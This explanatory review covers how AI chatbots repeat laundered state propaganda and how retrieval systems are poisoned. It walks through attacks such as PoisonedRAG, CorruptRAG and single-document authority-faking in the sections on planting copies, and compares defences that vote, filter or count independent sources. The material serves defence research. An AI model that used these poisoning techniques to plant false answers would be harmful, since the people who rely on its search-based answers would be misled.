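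For *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine questioned five models in English, German and French about 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation's misleading name helps it present itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary group Wagner, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it.

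*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 percent of 3,000 answers endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini about a claim that Ukraine was putting human flesh into meat products, it cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence. OpenAI replied that it has retired that model and had offered it only to developers.

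The answers contained 437 different links to the foundation's material, across sites that supported one another. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) calls making one source look like many "synthetic laundering." He also argues that the operation set up its pages for machines to read, citing the fact that 98 percent of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text.

That last figure is weak evidence of intent. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that a standard WordPress plugin adds the setting by default. The same setting appears on Demos's page and on the Euronews article that launched the report. The post also objects that the questions were leading and that the test didn't separate what models retrieved from what they had learned in training. Both objections limit what the report can prove about Russian strategy, but a reader who got the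 answer about meat products was still misled.

The latest test, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), looked only at topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent. The models differed more in how they treated those claims. Claude flagged or contradicted 60 percent of the claims it repeated and presented 28 percent as true. Mistral flagged or contradicted 20 percent and presented 48 percent as true. Overall, about 20 percent of Claude's answers and 34 percent of Mistral's presented such claims as true.

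One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Tracing several reports to one origin in this way is close to what a careful reader would do. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked, ranging from "no evidence" to a plain yes. Auditors who ask each question only once can therefore easily record the wrong result.

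### Copies of RT and lists of banned domains

The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022. *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024) traced where RT's articles appeared afterward using the Information Laundromat, a tool that looks for matching text and technical details across websites. The ban had removed RT itself from search results in the EU, but those results still contained more than 3,000 links to pages on 316 other domains, all identical or nearly identical to RT articles. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), one of the study's publishers, does not count sharing a link on social media as laundering, presumably because a link shows where it leads.

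The true number is probably higher, because a count of identical and near-duplicate text leaves out most machine rewrites and translations.

In a follow-up covering September and October 2024, Big News Network carried RT's material more often than any other site. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the company behind it runs more than 500 other websites that present themselves as local news. Aggregation on this scale is a hard case because the company may simply want cheap articles, but a reader in the EU still gets a banned outlet's text from what looks like a local paper.

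RT also evades the ban without an intermediary. In March 2022 it registered swentr.site ("rtnews" spelled backwards). Many internet providers block rt.com, but the mirror opened throughout the EU when DFRLab checked. The Alliance for Securing Democracy counted 308 links to mirror sites and duplicate channels posted by the official accounts of RT and Sputnik in 2024. A mirror like swentr.site gets past the filter, but anyone who opens it can still see that it belongs to RT.

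Domain lists also go out of date. An investigation published by EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, found that Germany's list of blocked sites was incomplete and relied on irregular monitoring. DFRLab reported in March 2026 that Gagauznews, which carried banned content into Moldova, had renamed itself Media Pulse Moldova and continued operating.

Even a good exclusion list may not change a chatbot's answers. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 answers with and without it. With the list, the number of answers that drew on search results including those sites fell from 30 to one. Yet 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but its result fits the RT findings, since a list can remove a publisher's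 domains while the publisher's claims remain on unlisted pages.

### Invented intermediaries

Some operations create the intermediary themselves instead of waiting for someone to copy their claims. Ron Stoner demonstrated this in 2026 with a website he registered for about $12. He posted a press release announcing that he had won the world championship of 6 Nimmt!, a German card game that has no such championship. He then added the title to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only his own site. When he asked several chatbots who the champion was, they named him.

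Stoner calls this circular citation, but strictly it is a chain, because Wikipedia cited the website, which cited no source. The two pages agreed, but they had the same author. A reader who followed the footnote would have found a page that confirmed the claim. The same thing happens to the resident who checks the chatbot's pool figure against the portal.

Stoner reports only one test question and doesn't say how often he asked it. He didn't test the website or the Wikipedia edit alone, so the press release by itself might have been enough. The question was also easy to manipulate because no other page named a champion. His prediction that future models will learn the title in training is untested. The false entry had been in Wikipedia since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes of his article's publication, which suggests that nobody had checked it until he drew attention to it.

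Supporters of governments launder sources in more elaborate ways. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, often starts with a video of a fake witness. Obscure blogs and Telegram channels spread the story, and careless Western outlets then repeat it without saying where it came from, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*. Some of the operation's stories have appeared on websites posing as local newspapers. NewsGuard's analysts recount in Lawfare that in July 2024 leading chatbots failed to recognise sites such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as Russian propaganda.

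Another Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. Its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, so it gained little from the laundering. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used a false think tank and false journalists.

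#### Paid recommendations

Companies also have reasons to hide who wrote a recommendation. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the business of getting chatbots to retrieve and cite content. Miller counts more than 50 companies that offer it and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion by 2034.

Much of this work is ordinary marketing. A hotel that rewrites its own page so a chatbot can quote it hides nothing. But Hannah Perry, one of the Demos authors, told Nilsson-Julien that the industry also edits material on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. If the hotel pays for a Reddit post that reads like a guest's opinion, and a chatbot recommends the hotel because of it, the post meets all four conditions.

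The builder in the pool example would have an even easier task than the hotel, because few pages discuss pool contractors in a small town. Three paid posts under different names could supply most of what a chatbot finds, and some models would treat their agreement as confirmation. There is much less public evidence on how often this succeeds than there is for state propaganda, perhaps because nobody has audited chatbots' shopping advice on the same scale.

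### Manipulation, or a lack of better sources?

NewsGuard and DFRLab believe the Pravda network exists largely to influence language models. Alyukov and colleagues think it appears in answers mostly because of data voids, topics on which a search finds little reliable material. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about what the operators want and the second about when their pages reach an answer.

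The best evidence of intent is that the network has almost no human readers. It publishes about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, yet one of its main English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard. A publisher that wanted readers would probably have changed its approach. But a contractor paid by volume would produce the same figures, and Alyukov and colleagues cite research showing that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

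NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Pravda sites have carried his stories, but NewsGuard doesn't report that he runs the network, so his remark is only indirect evidence of its operators' aims.

The network's articles could also influence models through training, separately from search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Models could therefore have learned from the articles, but their presence in the archive doesn't show that any model's answers changed.

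The evidence better supports the data-void explanation of when the pages appear. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims linked to Pravda, although those answers came from only three questions. If the network could displace good reporting by volume alone, some of those answers should have linked to it. ISD found two links in 300 answers on topics that the world's press covers daily, which also supports the data-void explanation.

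Alyukov and colleagues go further and argue that the network probably isn't aiming at data voids, since it translates everything and doesn't concentrate on obscure topics. That inference is weaker, because when translation costs almost nothing, an operator who publishes everything will cover obscure topics too, without having to single them out.

An invented event is also a data void from the start. No newspaper had reported that Volnoye was still in Ukrainian hands, because nothing had happened there to report. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for reliable journalism, which would help with neglected subjects, but reporters can't refute a story before someone makes it up. In the hours or days before reporters refute it, the laundered copies may be all a chatbot can find.

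## Planting copies and rewrites to poison retrieval

Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a collection so that a system retrieves them and gives an answer the attacker chose. An attacker who can guess what people will ask can tailor these documents to the retriever. The attacker can add text, for example by editing Wikipedia, setting up a website or saving a file in an employer's archive, but can't change the retriever, the language model or the user's question. Some attackers only want the system to refuse to answer, but most research concerns those who want a particular wrong answer to a particular question.

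Unlike laundering a claim, planting a document doesn't require hiding who wrote it. The Pravda network may use both methods, and the builder who wants the contract for a new pool could use both on one fake news site.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2025) describes the attack that later studies use for comparison. A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that its embedding is close enough to the question's for the text to be among the *k* passages the system fetches. The generation condition is that a language model given only this text would produce the attacker's chosen answer. The conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but doesn't answer it. The attack therefore builds each text from two parts, one for each condition, and uses a language model to write the part with the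 false claim.

The test used 100 questions from each of three collections, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and added five planted texts per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could neither read the collection nor query the retriever or the model. The language model PaLM 2 still gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions on Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of Wikipedia passages, 99 percent on HotpotQA and 91 percent on MS MARCO.

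On NQ, texts that met only the retrieval condition succeeded 3 percent of the time. Texts with only the false claim succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the rate wasn't higher because the retriever often missed them.

These rates mainly show how easily a few texts among millions can take over the results for one question, not that models favor false passages over true ones. With five texts planted and five retrieved, the planted texts filled 96 percent of the places on NQ, so the model rarely received a genuine passage.

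### What simple filters missed

Zou and colleagues had the language model write each of the five planted texts separately, with some randomness, so they make the same claim in different words. Removing exact duplicates therefore changed none of the success rates. MinHash would probably have missed these texts too, as it missed the machine rewrites of news articles.

Filtering by perplexity also failed. The planted texts are fluent, so any threshold that caught most of them flagged many genuine texts too. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on NQ slightly, from 97 to 87 percent.

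Retrieving more passages helped most. With 50 passages, the attack still succeeded on 41 percent of HotpotQA questions, down from 99 percent, even though at most five of the passages were planted. Many of the genuine passages probably didn't contain the answer, so they could dilute the false claim but not contradict it.

### Attacks with a single document

An attacker can seldom plant enough texts to outnumber the true ones, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The paper proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. According to the summary in *ToxicRAG* (2026), this text describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current.

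Genuine corrections have the same form. The newspaper's Tuesday article about the pool also says an earlier figure was wrong and gives a new one. A filter that removed every page with such a statement would lose the only page with the right cost.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) tested a different single-document attack on six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The planted document addresses every part of the question and carries a recent date and a claim of backing from a respected institution. The system retrieved five passages per question. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded on 78 to 87 percent of questions, depending on the collection, compared with 45 to 60 percent for a single PoisonedRAG text.

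A planted document's claim of authority matters most when correct documents outnumber it. For 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, the researchers mixed correct documents with documents whose answers they had changed. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the false answer.

| Share of documents that were correct | Plain false document | False document with claimed authority |
|---|---|---|
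| 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

A majority of correct documents was good protection against a plain lie, but GPT-4o still failed on almost half the questions when the lie came with an invented endorsement. Removing duplicates is therefore only a partial defense against poisoning, since an attacker may not need any copies. *ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, puts the repetition inside a single document that cites several supposedly independent authorities, so the model reads several endorsements where a program that counts documents finds only one.

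Extra copies still help a weaker text. In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) retrieved ten passages per question from NQ and planted either one or three PoisonedRAG texts. Planting three texts instead of one raised the success rate by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model.

Xi and colleagues also tested a more realistic search that combined several retrieval methods. With this search, one PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 15 to 59 percent of questions. A text optimised through repeated trials against the target system succeeded on 49 to 100 percent, and on 49 to 55 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the strongest model tested. This optimisation takes many attempts, so a website that limits or monitors queries could make it difficult. A defence called RAGuard, which retrieves extra passages and filters them, cut the optimised attack's success rate to 10 to 16 percent on a smaller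 model. A larger version of the attack raised the rate to 23 to 28 percent.

### Does more true text protect?

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks on five standard collections and two enlarged versions of each. The attacks were much weaker on the enlarged collections. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on NQ. Each cell shows the attack's success rate, followed in brackets by the share of the five retrieved passages that were planted.

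| Attack | Original NQ | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

The added texts contained the correct answers and were close in meaning to the questions under attack, unlike a random sample of the web. In the original collection, most questions retrieved only one correct text, which left room for the planted ones. The added texts took those places, as the bracketed figures show. Much of the protection therefore came from crowding, the same effect that lets four versions of the wrong pool story push out the correction.

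Redundant true text does protect against poisoning, then, but a data void has little or none of it. Even in the large expansion of MS MARCO, the stronger version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 44 percent of questions. Judging by the retrieval scores, the benchmark planted five texts per question for every attack in the table, including CorruptRAG, so it doesn't show how well a single planted text would do against so much true text.

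Copies of a true report may be as useful as new reporting for crowding out a lie. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* with 432 combinations of settings. Adding a second database with the same documents, but without the planted false ones, lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Planting the false documents in the second database as well raised the rate by 6.2 points. Both effects were smaller than the 16.9-point difference between the two language models tested.

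Removing duplicates can help an attacker. Suppose a search returns five verbatim reprints of a true story and five machine rewrites of a lie. A filter that compares word sequences reduces the reprints to one page but keeps all five rewrites, so pages repeating the lie now outnumber the true story five to one.

The 2026 studies by Xi and colleagues and by Pereira and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest current models may resist better, since some of them handle dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt states the dependence. However, a planted document does not disclose its dependence on other documents.

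### Voting over passages

If a model reads all the passages together, one persuasive document can affect how it treats the rest. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduce RobustRAG, which prevents this by isolating the passages. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and RobustRAG then combines the answers, so a document that claims the backing of three institutions still influences only one of them.

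For multiple-choice questions, the system can simply count votes. Let *k*′ be the number of planted passages. Among the answers from the remaining genuine passages, let *c*₁ be the votes for the leading answer and *c*₂ those for the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if

*c*₁ − *c*₂ > *k*′

If one of ten passages is planted and the votes from the other nine split six to three, the planted vote can't overturn the three-vote lead. If three passages are planted and the other seven votes split five to two, the lead is still three, but the attacker can force a tie, so the guarantee no longer holds.

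Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, each at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones. In the main tests, with one bad passage in ten, the method cut the success of known attacks from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 38 percent of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, whatever the planted passage contained.

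*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each passage, but then looks for contradictions. A classifier compares every pair of answers, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. With ten NQ passages, the top-ranked of which contained hidden instructions, GPT-4o-mini answered 59.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 31.2 percent without the defense.

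The proof behind this method holds only if at most one fifth of the passages are bad, or just under half if the classifier never makes a mistake. For ten passages, those limits are two and four. The proof also limits how often the classifier can label two genuine answers as contradictory. The limit is about 6 percent with eight genuine passages and lower with more.

Shen and colleagues justify the bound by arguing that search engine developers have spent decades making it hard to push bad pages to the top. That is a fair point for popular questions, but rewrites can outrank originals without any attack, and an attacker may have little competition on an obscure topic. Xiang and colleagues trust rankings less and treat both rank and date as signals that an attacker can manipulate.

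Both methods can fail without an attacker. If the retriever returns the four versions of the pool story that give $2.4 million and the correction that gives $1.4 million, the wrong figure wins by four votes to one.

### Filtering tight clusters

By contrast, TrustRAG treats a tight cluster of similar passages as a warning sign, because texts planted for one question usually resemble each other closely. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), it groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes those that seem inconsistent with the other evidence or with the model's own knowledge.

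In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, this defence was the most effective of seven. On the original NQ, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 5 percent, while RobustRAG cut it to 31 percent. RobustRAG was at a disadvantage because planted texts filled nearly all the retrieved places, leaving no majority of genuine texts for it to find.

TrustRAG answered 68 percent of those questions correctly, which is surprising given that 96 percent of the retrieved passages were planted. After the filter removed them, the model had almost nothing left to read. Most of the correct answers probably came from what it had learned in training, which wouldn't help with obscure facts such as the cost of a small town's pool.

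A cluster of similar texts also looks more suspicious in the standard collections than it would in the news, where near-copies are common. Most NQ questions retrieve only one correct text, so several similar answers to one NQ question are probably planted.

### Two searches with six copies each

In the first of two invented searches, a resident asks whether the town's pool is safe. The system retrieves ten passages. The builder planted six of them, all machine rewrites of one false article that says the roof may collapse. Three are genuine and report that the pool passed its inspection, and the other is about a different pool.

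In the second, the resident asks whether the pool is open today. A news agency has correctly reported that the pool closed on Friday because of a burst pipe, and six newspapers have printed the story with small cuts. Two older passages give the normal opening hours, and two others are irrelevant. The table assumes that the filters detect what they are designed to detect and that irrelevant passages aren't counted in the vote.

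| Method | Is the pool safe? Six rewrites of a lie | Is the pool open? Six reprints of a true story |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over all passages | Wrong, 6 to 3 | Right, 6 to 2 |
| Remove near-duplicates by wording, then vote | Wrong, 6 to 3 | Wrong, 2 to 1 |
| Remove the tight cluster, then vote | Right, 3 to 0 | Wrong, 2 to 0 |

No method gets both answers right. The guarantees for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG don't cover the first search, because six bad passages in ten are too many. ReliabilityRAG would keep the six rewrites as the largest consistent set and discard the inspection reports. Its preference for higher-ranked passages wouldn't help, since it applies only to ties.

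The cluster filter gets the first answer right only while the rewrites closely resemble one another. The builder could give each one a different witness, date and engineer, which would also weaken a test based on new names and numbers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes the general point that a defence that looks only at the text depends on something the attacker controls. Loosening the filter to catch more varied rewrites would risk catching independent reports of the same event too.

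In the second search, the cluster filter removes the only current information, so the resident goes to a closed pool. Such false alarms could easily outnumber real attacks. Suppose an attacker targets one question in 1,000, and every attack produces a tight cluster, but so do 10 percent of ordinary questions about the news. Out of 100,000 questions, the filter would flag 100 attacks and 9,990 ordinary questions, so 99 percent of its alarms would be false.

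Giving each group of copies a single vote would correct the first answer, since the lie would lose three votes to one, but not the second. There, the true story would still lose two to one unless the system also detected that the opening hours were older than the closure.

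## Counting independent sources instead of documents

A system that gives each group of copies a single vote has to decide which documents depend on one another and how much weight to give each group. Database researchers worked on both problems long before chatbots searched the web, because websites that list the same facts often copy them from each other.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

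The method in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) treats shared errors as much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose two sources give the same true value for *t* items, the same false value for *f* items and different values for *d* items. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sources are dependent are

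odds = [*α*/(1 − *α*)] × *T*^*t* × *F*^*f* × *D*^*d*

*T* = 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − *ε*),  *F* = 1 − *c* + *cn*/*ε*,  *D* = 1 − *c*

Here *α* is the probability of dependence before any comparison, *c* is the share of a copier's values that it copies, *ε* is the chance that a separately gathered value is wrong, and *n* is the number of possible wrong values. In one of their tests, Dong and colleagues set *α* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *ε* = 0.2 and *n* = 100. Each shared truth then multiplies the odds of dependence by 1.2, each shared error by 400 and each difference by 0.2. From the initial 20 percent, ten shared truths raise the probability of dependence to 61 percent, while one shared error raises it to 99 percent.

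Suppose a town's newspaper, a portal and the next town's paper each list the costs of ten council projects online. The town's newspaper gets two costs wrong, including the pool's, and the portal copies its list. The next town's paper gets all ten right.

| Pair | Same true cost | Same wrong cost | Different costs | Probability of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and portal | 8 | 2 | 0 | Over 99.99% |
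| Newspaper and next town's paper | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| Portal and next town's paper | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4% |

The method gives the first source for a value one vote. Each later source's vote is the probability that it didn't copy the value from the earlier ones, which is the product of (1 − *cP*) over those sources, where *P* is the probability of dependence. When all three sites agree on a cost, their votes total 1 + 0.2 + 0.94, or about 2.1 instead of 3. For the pool, the wrong figure still wins by 1.2 votes to 1, a smaller margin than in a plain count.

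The table also assumes that we already know which costs are wrong. Dong and colleagues have to estimate that too, so their program alternates between estimating which sources are dependent and using the discounted votes to choose the likely true values. It then uses those values to estimate dependence again. In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sites copy from a third that makes mistakes. A majority vote gets three of the employers wrong. Discounting the copies leaves one wrong, and giving more weight to sources that seem accurate corrects it.

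The method also worked on real data from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books, Dong and colleagues compared the author lists that each method chose with the names on the covers. Majority voting was right for 71 percent of the books. Discounting copies raised this to 83 percent, and also weighting stores by their accuracy raised it to 87 percent. Weighting by accuracy without discounting copies reached 79 percent. When only the ten most copied stores voted, they were right for 58 percent, so frequent copying was a poor sign of accuracy.

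Unlike word overlap, errors can sometimes show who copied from whom. If a site is far more accurate on the items it shares with another site than on the rest, it probably copied those items, according to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009).

This is harder to apply to news because the calculation needs many items that both sources cover, and a question about a pool has only one answer. A search company could compare two sites across years of articles. The algorithms in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) can compare thousands of sources in seconds, but they work on structured data, so a program would first have to extract the facts from prose. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the principle also stops working when sites copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share.

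Copying can also be hard to detect. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues with 25 other sources, even 1,000 sites that copied everything from one bad source could not overturn a single true value. Six sites could overturn one when each copied about half of its other values and filled in the rest at random, because they then looked independent.

### One report per copy chain

Metales and colleagues tested the same principle on news claims in November 2026. They continually trained a small language model on claims from a stream of reports, and a larger model acted as a judge, approving or rejecting each claim. The judge received either every report of a claim so far or only the earliest report from each copy chain the detector had found.

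Each simulated stream contained 500 true claims and 171 lies, spread over 30 days. Half of the true claims had one origin, 30 percent had two and 20 percent had three. The lies came in three kinds of attack. In the copy attack, one report had ten verbatim copies. In the rewrite attack, the ten copies used different words. In the collusion attack, two sources agreed on a lie without copying each other.

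The simulation decided at random whether the word-overlap detector linked each copy, using the previously measured rates of 92 percent for edited reprints and zero for rewrites. Showing one report per chain lowered the share of copied lies that each judge accepted, from 57 to 33 percent for phi4, 56 to 35 percent for Llama 3.2, 63 to 47 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 to 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash improved least, probably because it already accepted most single reports. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Because the detector linked no rewrites, it made no difference in that attack.

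Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the detectors on the text, adding the test that looks for new names and numbers. The table shows the share of claims accepted. The last column gives the results for a rule that uses no judge and accepts any claim that appears in two separate chains.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain | Two chains, no judge |
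|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, copied | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% | 1% |
| Lies, rewritten | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% | 10% |
| Lies, rewritten with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% | 45% |
| Lies, collusion | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% | 99% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 50% |

Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. The drop was larger for Llama 3.2 because repetition had increased its acceptance of true claims as well as false ones.

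Metales and colleagues warn that the result for copied lies is partly circular. They took the copies from chains that the same word-overlap detector had found, so the detector was almost certain to link them again. It linked 5,126 of 5,130, compared with 92 percent of the reprints in the earlier test. The rewrites don't have this problem, so their fall from 67 to 14 percent is better evidence than the copied lies' fall from 57 to 9 percent.

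Even the rewrite results come from favourable conditions. The test reused 20 sets of rewrites for all the lies, and the judges read only the sentence with the claim, not the article. Both judges are small models that accepted at most about half of the true claims, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a strong judge would gain.

### One missed copy in ten

A detector that finds 92 percent of copies seems reliable until an attacker sends ten of them. If each copy has a separate 8 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one passes as a new source is

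1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

This is also the share of copied lies that the two-chain rule accepted in the simulation, because a lie appears twice if the detector misses even one copy. With 20 copies, the chance of a miss rises to 81 percent. To keep it at 5 percent with ten copies, the detector would have to find 99.5 percent of copies.

Real misses are less evenly spread. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the full detector missed 6 percent of them. If the misses were independent, at least one rewrite would get through for 46 percent of the articles, but this happened for only 15 percent. For rewrites with invented details, the expected figure was 90 percent and the observed figure was 50 percent. Whether a rewrite escapes detection seems to depend mostly on the original article, perhaps on how many names and numbers it contains. An attacker who found a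 suitable article could therefore get a much larger share of rewrites through than the average miss rate suggests.

The two-chain rule resembles the newsroom practice of asking for a second source, but it works badly when a program applies it. It accepts a lie whenever the detector misses a copy or two sources collude, and it rejects every true claim that only one outlet has reported. If only one reporter attends a small town's council meetings, the rule would reject nearly everything the reporter's newspaper publishes about the council. In the simulation, the rule accepted 80 percent of true claims when a fifth of them had a single origin, but 22 percent when four fifths did. It also accepted 43 to 46 percent of the copied lies.

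The number of chains is more useful as information for the judge than as a test the claim must pass. Metales and colleagues suggest letting the judge answer that there isn't enough independent evidence yet, so the system can wait instead of accepting or rejecting the claim.

### What a group should contribute

Showing the judge only the earliest report from each chain would fail on the pool story. Both detectors would probably put the newspaper's correction in the same chain as the portal's earlier copy, so the judge would not receive the right figure.

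*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the differences. It takes a grouping from an earlier step, removes exact copies within each group, and gives the language model one record per group with all the distinct passages. For the pool, the record would contain both figures and the editor's note that explains them.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much wrong groupings matter, using four models with four to eight billion parameters. The models chose between two answers, one of which had 160 words of supporting text. Splitting text from one source into four records instead of one raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words were identical. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Part of these effects comes from formatting, because four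 records have more headers and labels. When they kept the formatting constant, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points.

With four differently worded versions of one marketing text, splitting raised the probability for three models and lowered it for Mistral-7B. Putting each group in one record therefore controls what text a model receives, but not how much weight the model gives it.

Nor should a group always count as exactly one report. Suppose several reporters read the same council budget, and each may misread it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* models this with two errors, one in the document, with variance *σ*², and one in each reading, with variance *ν*². The average of *m* readings has variance

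*σ*² + *ν*²/*m*

If errors in the budget and errors in reading it each have a variance of 1, a single reading has a variance of 2. The average of four readings has a variance of 1.25, but no number of readings can bring it below 1, because averaging doesn't reduce errors in the budget itself.

In an experiment, a small language model estimated a fictional company's revenue up to 32 times from the same memo. A program that treated the estimates as independent calculated 95 percent ranges for the revenue. These ranges contained the true revenue 94 percent of the time with one estimate, but only 26 percent of the time with 32. For a second program, which accounted for the estimates' shared source, the rate stayed between 85 and 94 percent. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, the two programs did equally well.

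### Evidence outside the wording

Grouping by similarity can fail even when the full text is available. In another part of the same study, the number of groups found by an embedding-based filter changed by 1.4 on average when the style of the reports changed, but by only 0.04 when the real number of sources changed fourfold.

Metales and colleagues suggest adding the signals that journalists use: agency credits, ownership, publication times and shared errors. Credits and an ownership register could in principle explain three quarters of the real copies in their labelled sample. Each signal has its own weaknesses:

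| Signal | What it can show | How copying loses it | How someone can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency credit | The text came from the named agency | An editor cuts the line | Typing an agency's name on a page |
| Ownership register | Two titles have the same owner and may share articles | The register survives, but may not list the scraper | Running sites through shell companies |
| Publication time | A page can't be the source of an earlier one | The copy gets a new date | Changing the date on the page |
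| Shared error | The texts probably have a common origin | A copyist corrects the error | Adding a different error to each copy |
| Digital signature | The holder of a key signed this content | An upload or rewrite removes it | Stealing a key, or signing a false statement |

By Wednesday, the shared error is the only one of these left in the rewritten pool story. Once the correction shows that the $2.4 million figure is wrong, the figure connects the story to the newspaper. But the match doesn't prove that the rewriter used the newspaper's text, because the council itself may have given several reporters the wrong figure.

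The portal published first, so going by publication times would wrongly make it look like the original. A search engine's record of when it first found each page is harder to fake than the date on the page, but it would probably show the same order.

#### Signed provenance

A digital signature is the strongest of these signals as long as it stays attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A publisher attaches a manifest, a signed record of who made a file and how it has changed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that anyone can edit ordinary metadata, such as a date or a byline, but that changing a signed record invalidates the signature. A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true, so a reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

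Signing is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). For images, a watermark can survive some of these steps and point to a fuller record stored elsewhere, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining the two. For text, version 2.4 of the C2PA standard offers three methods, one of which hides the manifest in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting, according to the project page of a reference implementation for text. A scraper that copies the newspaper's article might therefore copy the signature too, but a language model that rewrites the article produces new text without it.

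If the newspaper had signed and timestamped the pool story before sending it to the portal, a search engine could also tell that the newspaper's version came first. C2PA's guidance describes trusted timestamps as proof that a file existed at a given time.

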